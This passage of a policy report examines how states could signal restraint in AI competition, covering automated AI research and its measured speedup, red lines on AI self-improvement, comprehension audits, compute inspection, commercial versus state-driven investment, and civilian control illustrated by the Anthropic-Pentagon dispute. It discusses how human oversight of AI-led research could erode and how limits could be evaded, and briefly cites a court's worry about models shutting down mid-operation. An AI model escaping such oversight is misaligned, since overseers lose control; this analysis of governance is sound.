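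The effect on the pace of AI progress is harder to estimate. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, applied a standard economic model to the eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, this implies that their total output rose by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. Progress would speed up by less, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research guesses that people would have to work about five times faster to double the overall pace of progress. It also quotes Anthropic's much more cautious view that a doubling would take about ten times the productivity gain Anthropic was then seeing.

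METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. According to Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. The tenfold speedup is still hypothetical, but METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

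### From a red line to a two-week wait

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a set of red lines for AI at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. One barred AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance" (quoted in Bodkin et al.). The agreement did not bind any government, but it shows that Chinese and Western experts could accept the principle.

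Read literally, the rule forbids little of what companies now do. When Claude "leads" a task, it does most of the work from a broad request, and a person supervises and approves the result. A company could let AI lead all its research this way and still comply. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person approving does not understand the work. They propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they can't, they would have to stop developing it until they can. Nobody has tried this at a frontier company.

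Other limits would restrict the research itself. Lifland and colleagues suggest capping the compute that companies use for research on AI capabilities and making them wait before they use a new model to develop the next one. The strictest rule would ban fully automated improvement but let companies use AI as an assistant.

Company commitments are mostly conditional. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work it cannot make safe enough, and admits it does not know how to reach full self-improvement safely. It still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

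On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a more specific limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate. If the decisive stretch of self-improvement takes six generations of models, as he supposes for the sake of argument, Anthropic's waits would add at most 84 days in total, and the law Amodei wants would add 12 to 18 months. Either delay could be shorter in practice, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

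Governments have mainly asked developers for information. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York, Illinois and the European Union also have rules for frontier developers, which METR summarises in a guide for laboratory staff. OpenAI wants the law to make companies publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

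### What a rival could observe

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 ways to track automated research and its effects. They suggest that outsiders begin by estimating how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its compute. They think companies could report more sensitive figures, such as how much research spending goes on machines instead of people, to governments in confidence. These measures would be much less useful to a suspicious rival than to the companies and policymakers they were designed to inform.

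Staff numbers are an unreliable sign of whether a company has automated its AI research. A company that automates might employ fewer researchers, but it might also hire more people to direct its agents. A company could also cut staff because it had run out of money. A state that wanted to hide automation could keep everyone on the payroll.

Scientific publications are no better as evidence. A laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing might have started automating its research in secret, or it might only want to protect its methods from competitors. A cheating laboratory could also keep publishing the work of its human researchers.

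The division of compute between training and running models looks more promising, because research agents are trained models, and a company that used more of them would devote more of its compute to running models. However, gaining customers would cause the same change. A limit on one model may also barely affect total use. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure facilities. Over the following week, Astra-class models' share of the chips in one kind of training fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. These figures imply that an observer who could see only total use would have seen a drop of about 2 percent.

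Reports required by law would help a rival only if it could read and trust them. The SB 53 summaries do not have to show how much research AI does, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. Companies can also describe the same evidence in different ways. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

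Independent evaluators face a version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Similarly, evidence good enough to reassure Beijing about automated research might also show Chinese laboratories how to automate their own research.

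Whistleblowers could expose a deliberate breach, but automation may leave fewer people who know enough to do so. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and thinks colleagues are losing the ability to take real ownership of research done by models. An employee who did not know what the agents had done could still honestly report that a person had approved every step.

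### How quickly research could resume

A state that stopped automated research would still have the models, chips and staff to resume within days, unlike a state that had left data centres unbuilt. The faster automated research is by then, the more the state would gain by resuming, and the more its rivals would need the limit to hold. If a rival takes three months to notice the breach, confirm it and respond, a state whose research runs at twice the old pace would do what once took six months, and at ten times the old pace it would do what once took two and a half years.

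A state could also break the limit gradually, without anyone deciding to. A programmer might ask an AI to fix one error, then to run an experiment, then to choose the next ten. No single request clearly turns assistance into automated research. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could define a useful red line, and one thought that making a line more concrete would make it less relevant to the real danger.

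Banning AI assistance altogether would be clearer, but companies would resist. METR (2026) struggled to repeat an experiment on AI coding tools because developers and tasks that may benefit most from AI dropped out of the sample. A government that banned such tools in its laboratories would put itself at a large disadvantage, and would still have to show that nobody was using them through a private account.

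An aggressive government would give up more than a restrained one by obeying a limit on automating AI research, because only the aggressive government wants the dominance that faster research might bring. But if rivals cannot detect breaches, the aggressive government can accept the limit and ignore it. Both types would then sign, so rivals could learn little from the promise about which type a government is.

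### Would inspected data centres help?

Automated research needs a lot of computing power, which inspectors can look for. The Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment used about $18,000 of compute over 800 hours of work, or $22.50 an hour. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, each agent used the equivalent of nine. The 10,000 copies that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would need about 90,000 H100s, close to the 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find difficult to hide. A thousand agents would need 9,000, about as many as a site near the limit of satellite detection could power. The number of chips needed will fall as chips and software get better at running agents.

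Monitoring in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* begins by distinguishing training from the use of existing models. At known sites, inspectors would have to do more than this to limit automated research, because research agents are existing models in use. A state could instead put its research chips in separate buildings, accept a limit on their number and let inspectors count them. But a laboratory could still run research agents in the buildings that serve customers by posing as one of its own clients. To rule this out, inspectors would have to look at what customers were asking the models to do, which companies and their clients would be unlikely to accept.

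Comprehension audits could check whether people still direct the research at declared sites. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff understood only nine-tenths of the work, 22 audits would have a 90 percent chance of exposing at least one failure. But the auditors would learn the laboratory's best methods, so neither government is likely to admit the other's auditors. Auditors also could not question anyone about a project the state had hidden from them.

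Inspectors could more easily stop a state from using what its AI agents discover than stop the research itself. A better training method produces a frontier model only when someone runs it on many chips, and inspectors at known sites have some chance of detecting that. A limit on large training runs, checked by inspectors, would therefore restrain automated research indirectly. The state could still save up its discoveries and use them all at once after leaving the agreement, so rivals would have less time to respond than they would expect from the size of its data centres.

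A limit on automated research would be a poor signal by itself, even though it directly addresses the fear of a DSA. Rivals could not observe it well, an aggressive state could easily fake it, and any state could abandon it within days. Inspecting data centres would make the limit easier to observe and harder to fake, but hardly any slower to abandon. A state that wants to calm fears of automated research would do better to cap its total compute, because a cap limits how many agents it can run, whatever they are working on, and takes far longer to reverse. A separate limit on automated research would then be useful mainly for slowing the algorithmic improvements that weaken the cap.

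## Commercial boom or state drive: how investment is read abroad

Until governments agree on caps or inspections, each has to judge for itself why its rivals are building so many data centres. In the United States most of the builders are companies that hope to make money from AI, but a rival government may still see their data centres as part of a national bid for dominance.

The profit motive offers rival states limited reassurance, because a company may expect superintelligence to be its most profitable product. If the company built it, its government could gain a decisive strategic advantage without having planned to. A rival therefore needs to know whether the state directs the work and whether it could take the results.

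### Five indicators

Outsiders can tell civilian from military technology more easily in some countries than in others. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that this depends partly on how much the government controls companies. Kot's signs of control include subsidies, state ownership, former officials among the executives, and "golden shares", which let a government veto a company's decisions. The table uses some of these signs and adds secrecy and customer demand.

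| Indicator | Commercial boom | State drive | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Customers, lenders and shareholders | The treasury, state banks and state funds | A government can let investors pay for what it wants |
| Who owns the companies | Private investors, including foreigners | The state, or private owners subject to a state veto | A government can steer companies it does not own |
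| Who gets priority access | Whoever pays most | The armed forces or government laboratories | Priority may be secret, or start only in a crisis |
| How secret the work is | Companies hide methods but sell products and publish accounts | The government classifies projects and restricts researchers' travel | Companies also hide their best work from competitors |
| Whether spending follows demand | Building slows when sales disappoint | Building continues anyway | Investors also overbuild in a bubble |

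Some of these indicators are much more informative than others. Suppose a rival sees a 30 percent chance that a boom is a state drive, and then learns that private investors are paying for nearly all of it. The rival would expect private funding 90 percent of the time in a commercial boom, but perhaps 70 percent of the time in a state drive too, since a government would be glad to save the money. Its estimate therefore falls only to 25 percent. Suppose instead it learned that the government had no priority claim on the computers. It might expect that 95 percent of the time in a boom and 40 percent in a state drive, so its estimate would fall from 30 percent to about 15 percent. Unfortunately, outsiders can see who pays much more easily than who has priority.

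### The American boom

American AI is overwhelmingly privately funded. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and equipment. That is about twenty times the cost, in today's money, of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. All four companies are publicly traded and publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders can compare their spending with their sales. Ownership is not entirely private, since the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

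Stargate is a private project to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, but Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025 and offered to use emergency declarations to speed up construction. The first investors were OpenAI, the software company Oracle, Japan's SoftBank and MGX, an investment fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. A government secretly seeking dominance would be unlikely to let a foreign state own part of the project. But OpenAI's announcement promised a "strategic capability" that would protect American national security.

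The Genesis Mission, by contrast, is a government programme. In his executive order of November 2025, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's and directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training scientific models and running AI agents. The order lists fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials, and does not set superintelligence as a goal. But the department is also responsible for American nuclear weapons, and leading AI companies have signed up as partners. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably see the mission either as ordinary science funding or as a link between those companies and the weapons laboratories.

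The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, had already proposed something much closer to a state drive. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. The same chapter treats China's state funding as part of an effort to dominate the technologies of the future.

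The commission cannot bind Congress, but Beijing may still take its proposals seriously. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), described the commission as hawkish. It quoted Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policymaking, not a neutral fact-finder.

Politicians of both parties also describe AI as a national contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as saying "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell as saying "we want to win against China". President Joe Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead.

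Some of this talk may have commercial origins. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology leaders, investors and foundations shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. Werner (2024) observes in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that OpenAI's Sam Altman used "we" for both himself and the United States when he appealed for huge investment in infrastructure. A company may talk this way to win public money or lighter regulation, but officials in Beijing can hear it as a statement of American aims.

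### The Chinese drive

The Chinese state pays for a larger share of its country's AI than the American state does. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that government-led funding in China probably exceeds what American federal and state governments invest, although American companies attract far more private money than Chinese ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment. Werner describes a separate state-led fund of $47.5 billion for chips.

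State money is weaker evidence of a bid for dominance in China than it would be in the United States, because Beijing supports so many industries. According to the USCC, a 2015 plan set market-share targets for electric cars, industrial robots and mobile phone chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that in the late 2010s, Chinese leaders saw AI as another field where state direction could help close the gap with the United States. An American Manhattan Project for AI would depart much further from normal practice, so a rival could infer more from it.

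China's main policy for using AI is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. One target is for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These priorities suggest that the government is more interested in spreading AI through the economy and public services than in concentrating its resources on superintelligence. But the plan also makes customer demand a less useful indicator. If companies buy AI to meet government adoption targets, a developer that builds only what its customers want is also building what the state wants.

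The evidence from ownership and secrecy is mixed. The AI company DeepSeek belongs to a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, but Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* places both in a technology district of Hangzhou that receives heavy state subsidies. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download. Yet *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that the authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. A government would not normally give such advice to a purely commercial industry, though it might if it feared losing trade secrets.

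### What each side believes about the other

Xiao (2025), in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, has some of the best evidence on how the Chinese military views American companies. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and found that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which appeared in 2016, led to a significant increase in military publications on AI. To estimate what the military would have published without AlphaGo, Xiao used the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison from a weighted mix of cases that followed a similar path beforehand. Xiao also read the texts and found that researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American state power, even though DeepMind was based in London and AlphaGo played a board game.

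This is good evidence that private ownership did not stop Chinese military researchers from seeing a company as part of a rival state. It is weaker evidence of what China's leaders feared, because military researchers may write about a foreign breakthrough to attract funding. The publications also cannot show whether anyone thought the United States was seeking a DSA.

Evidence about current Chinese views is mostly second-hand. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, from 2025, says that officials in Beijing know of the American belief that the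 first country to reach AGI will gain a DSA, but have probably not thought through its implications. This suggests that Beijing was not yet very frightened. That could change quickly if the recent acceleration in AI research continues, since Beijing's calm seems to depend on expecting slow progress.

Chinese media also offer a commercial explanation of American behaviour. In the state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) links talk of a race to companies' arguments for data centres and flexible regulation. Paraná still describes the result as a kind of security dilemma, in which American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance and Chinese advances then alarm Washington. So a reader who accepts that American companies are chasing profit may still not see the boom as harmless.

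American officials tend to see Chinese companies as instruments of the state. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) called China's release of open-weight models a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on China. *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of Chinese AI, says that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The Cairo Review article instead describes the leading developers as civilian companies with few or no military links.

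Kot traces how such beliefs affected policy. From the 1990s, the United States generally let Chinese civilian buyers have technology it denied to the Chinese military. As American officials found it harder to tell the two apart, they moved towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot warns that this is a single case and that other factors may have contributed. The thesis also cites research finding that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defence innovation more deeply than China does. If American officials regard such mixing as a warning sign in China, Chinese officials are likely to notice it in the United States.

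### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Several specialists think China is not racing to build AGI. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for it. An article in The Wire China likewise says that China is "not presently racing" towards it. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a longer passage in which he argues that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

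Johnson (2025) argues that this view misses how the Chinese system works. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs on a large scale. On Johnson's account, spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI support each other, so the emphasis on applications does not show that the Party is indifferent to AGI. Some Chinese companies are open about their interest in AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, chief executive of the developer Z.ai, describing a system that acts on the world, learns from the results and modifies its own model.

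Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* criticises Johnson for relying heavily on official uses of the term without properly addressing this ambiguity. It also reports Kyle Chan's earlier finding that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI, and that Xi did not mention it at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. But it notes that Ó hÉigeartaigh, on the other side of the dispute, acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

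The public evidence supports the sceptics' view of the government's current priorities. China's leaders want wide use of AI and independence from foreign suppliers, and some Chinese companies also want AGI. CNAS similarly sees a messy, still developing mix of motives. A secret military project would not appear in published plans, so this evidence cannot rule one out, though China's small share of the world's compute would make it harder for such a project to win. The government could also change its mind. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe everyone else is racing.

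### Why "it is only business" is a weak signal

Even a rival that correctly judges how close American companies are to the state may not find private ownership reassuring. Patell and Guest point out that the government can buy powerful AI from independent companies and may become more closely involved with them later. The same is true of China, where private companies have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the military, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

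Governments can also compel companies to help. The American Defense Production Act lets the president require firms to put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. China's defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property, and its intelligence law requires organisations to help with intelligence work. A restrained government and an aggressive one would both have these powers, so a rival cannot tell them apart by these laws.

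An aggressive government also has good reason to leave AI to the market for as long as possible. Investors bear the cost, competition speeds up the work, and data centres attract less suspicion than a military project would. The government needs to step in only when the technology is nearly powerful enough to give it a decisive advantage. Since the companies would already have the chips, models and staff, it could redirect them within days or weeks. An aggressive government can therefore say that the boom is commercial without giving up its plans, and the statement could be true until shortly before it steps in.

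### How to make the claim more convincing

Publishing contracts would help a little. If a government disclosed every agreement with a frontier developer, including any right to use the developer's computers first, rivals could see whether the government's role was growing. Many American and Chinese procurement notices are already public, but both governments can classify the ones that matter most. Each could publish the total value of its secret AI contracts without describing the work. A rival would still have to trust the total, although a large project would be hard to keep entirely out of the companies' accounts and staff numbers.

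A legal limit on requisition would go further. Congress could, for example, bar the government from taking more than 5 percent of any developer's compute without a public vote and 90 days' notice. Companies could sue to enforce the limit, and customers who lost service would complain. The government could evade the law more easily by taking only the computers that a company uses for research. Research used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and customers might not have noticed for months if the government had taken that half.

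Such a law would be more credible in the United States than in China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party. But even American courts might let a president override the law in an emergency, and a government close to a DSA could easily claim there was one. Foreign investors and customers would add some protection, because seizing the computers would break contracts with them and damage relations with their governments. Like other tied-hands signals, the law would do more to deter an early takeover than a takeover when a DSA was within reach.

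Leaders could also stop describing private AI as a national advantage, since doing so undermines the claim. More careful language would give foreign hawks fewer official statements to quote, though it would not prove restraint.

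## Civilian or military control of frontier AI

A government that says its rapid AI development is commercial could support the claim by having civilians decide how its armed forces may use frontier AI. A state that hoped to coerce its rivals would presumably want its military to have the best systems early and without conditions. If the military has to wait for those systems, get permission to use them or do without them, the state probably has other priorities.

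This reasoning holds only if civilian control makes military use slower, more visible or legally harder, and if the civilians in control can refuse some of the demands of the country's leaders. The American president and defence secretary are civilians, but they would be the ones deciding whether to exploit a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), so their authority over the generals does not reassure Beijing. Even a company or agency that can refuse them mostly affects how the state would use a DSA, and does little to stop the state from getting one, because the laboratories carry on as before.

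### The atomic precedent

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and after the war the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers help run the project's successor. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a commission of five civilians in charge of the laboratories, factories and nuclear material.

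The Atomic Energy Commission went on to build the weapons stockpile. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 299 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960, according to declassified government figures.

Civilian control caused some delay. In 1948 President Harry Truman turned down a military request for custody of the bombs, which stayed with the commission. But the act allowed the president to order the commission to hand weapons over, and in April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman sent nine to the Air Force. By the end of the decade the military held most of the stockpile. In November 1949 three of the five commissioners advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them less than three months later.

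Congress did not hold the programme back either. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the act and by then chaired the committee overseeing the commission, lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb. The act also imposed such strict secrecy that even Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs, lost access to nuclear information.

### How Moscow read American control

In August 1945, a year before the Atomic Energy Act put the American nuclear programme under a civilian commission, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. There is little sign that the commission changed Soviet views afterwards. Eight weeks after Truman signed the act, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, described American policy as "a striving for world supremacy" and attributed it to monopoly capital. An official who thought that capitalists drove American expansion had no reason to feel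 safer with civilians in charge.

The United States had also made a much bolder offer in June 1946, when its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the raw materials. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban the weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls.

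The Soviet Union called the Baruch Plan a scheme to preserve the American monopoly. This was partly propaganda, but the plan's timetable gave the charge some support. The Soviets would have had to open their territory and give up their own project early on, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage and would still have known how to make them afterwards. In July the US military exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll, and the Soviet newspaper Pravda wrote that the tests had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. The first Soviet reactor had been running for five days when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

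A more generous plan might also have failed, since Stalin probably wanted a bomb regardless. But the order of the steps would matter in AI too. If Washington insisted that China open its data centres and stop training before frontier AI was put under an international body, Beijing would have similar grounds for suspicion.

### The Pentagon and its AI suppliers

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for work on national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The combined maximum of $800 million is about an eighth of one percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. The contracts are therefore poor evidence that the military directs the industry, but they show that it can get access to the industry's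 technology cheaply.

A dispute with Anthropic then tested how much control a supplier keeps over a model the military uses. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model already in military use. The terms also allowed offensive cyber operations, so they gave no reassurance to a foreign government worried about cyberattacks on its nuclear command.

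In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include a clause permitting any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and agencies began cutting off access that day. The military got up to six months to switch suppliers, and Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving it in the meantime.

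Anthropic sued, and two courts have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. She blocked Trump's ban and struck down one of two supply-chain designations. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

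The Pentagon had other suppliers by then. On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on its AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Ten days later, the Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that 90 percent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to move by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One company's refusal thus caused the military about half a year of migration work, and it would have been a real obstacle only if the other companies had refused too.

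Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over its lawful military uses. The objection is reasonable on democratic grounds, since voters elect the president but not Anthropic's board. But a rival state may reasonably worry about armed forces that accept no limit except the law, which their own government interprets and can try to change.

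An analyst in Beijing could draw opposite lessons from the dispute. The company sued its government and won in one court, so it is clearly not just an arm of the state, which is how Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind. But the government also showed how much it wanted unrestricted use and how quickly it would punish a refusal.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Its stated purpose is to keep America leading the world in "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI in general. The members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press'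 *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds the vice president and the treasury secretary. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says the trade commission's chairman leads the force with Clayton.

This is a civilian body whose work is partly domestic and includes talking to consumers and religious groups. But the announcement gives it no power to intervene in dealings between the laboratories and the armed forces. Foreign governments may pay more attention to the intelligence chief and the body's name, which could suggest a military unit built to pursue superintelligence if translated literally.

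### Military-civil fusion in China

In 2015 Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy, under which China's civilian industry and armed forces are supposed to share technology, people and facilities. Since 2017 he has chaired a commission to promote it. American officials often cite the policy as a reason to treat Chinese technology companies as military ones. But the policy also suggests that China's leaders thought the two sectors were still too separate.

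Evidence on the frontier developers is mixed. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, and the Pentagon listed Tencent as a Chinese military company. Both companies objected. These are accusations by a rival government, which published little of its evidence. The Jamestown Foundation's finding about DeepSeek-based military tools is more concrete, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a contractor can build one without the developer's help. The finding shows that military-civil fusion reaches the firms that adapt models, but it is weaker evidence about the firms that train them.

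China would also find it harder than the United States to demonstrate civilian control. Its armed forces answer to the Communist Party through a military commission that Xi chairs, and no Chinese court could overrule Xi the way Judge Lin overruled Trump.

### What a state could do

| Measure | How a rival could check it | How fast an emergency order could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency in charge of frontier AI | Read the law and the budget, and see who signs the contracts | Within a day, if the law lets the leader reassign the work |
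| Ban on military access | Look at contracts and security clearances; rely on spies and leaks for the rest | Days to copy a model across, months to build it into military systems |
| Ceiling on the military's share of compute | Inspect contracts and job records at known data centres | Within days |
| Legislative oversight of secret programmes | Read the law, and watch for legislators who complain | At once if it rests on a minister's policy; more slowly if it rests on a law without exceptions |
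| Published rules on military use | Read the rules, but not whether the forces obey them | On the day a minister signs new ones |

Civilian control would be most convincing if the civilian agency held something the armed forces needed. The Atomic Energy Commission could keep control of the bombs because each bomb was in only one place. A trained model is a file, so an agency would lose control of it once anyone copied it for the military.

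A ban on military access would hurt an honest state too, because its forces would lose AI for defending their own networks while its rival's forces kept theirs. A ceiling on military computing power would do less harm, but it would have to be very low. The United States has roughly 14.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's figures. One percent of that is 145,000, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in a little over two months. Companies could also train a model on the other 99 percent and sell it to the military later.

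Security vetting might slow a reversal more than the technology would. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret projects. If no frontier developer had such a clearance, rivals would have some reason to think the military could not absorb frontier AI quickly. But the government could waive the vetting in an emergency, and courts might not stop it. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it heard the case, and was reluctant to manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

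Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive weapons projects. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting on such a programme and inform only four people on each of the relevant congressional committees. Congress could forbid these waivers for weapons derived from AI. It could also close gaps in the covert action rules that let a president tell only eight senior members of Congress, or report afterwards "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

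Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the wording would need care. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, whereas an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. New rules could also alarm rivals by suggesting that AI-derived weapons were close. Legislators would not necessarily restrain the president, as Senator Brien McMahon's enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb shows.

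Usage rules are the easiest measure to adopt. Patell and Guest propose that developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government would audit any removal of this safeguard and follow a public process to change the rules. But anyone who holds a trained model can easily retrain it to ignore such a principle, and rivals could not tell which version the military was running. Existing civilian law is little help. Constantin notes, for example, that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely.

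An aggressive state could accept almost all of these measures while giving up little, then issue the emergency order once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Civilian control is therefore weak evidence of benign intent, though it can make early or impulsive military use of AI less likely.

### Would open military control be clearer?

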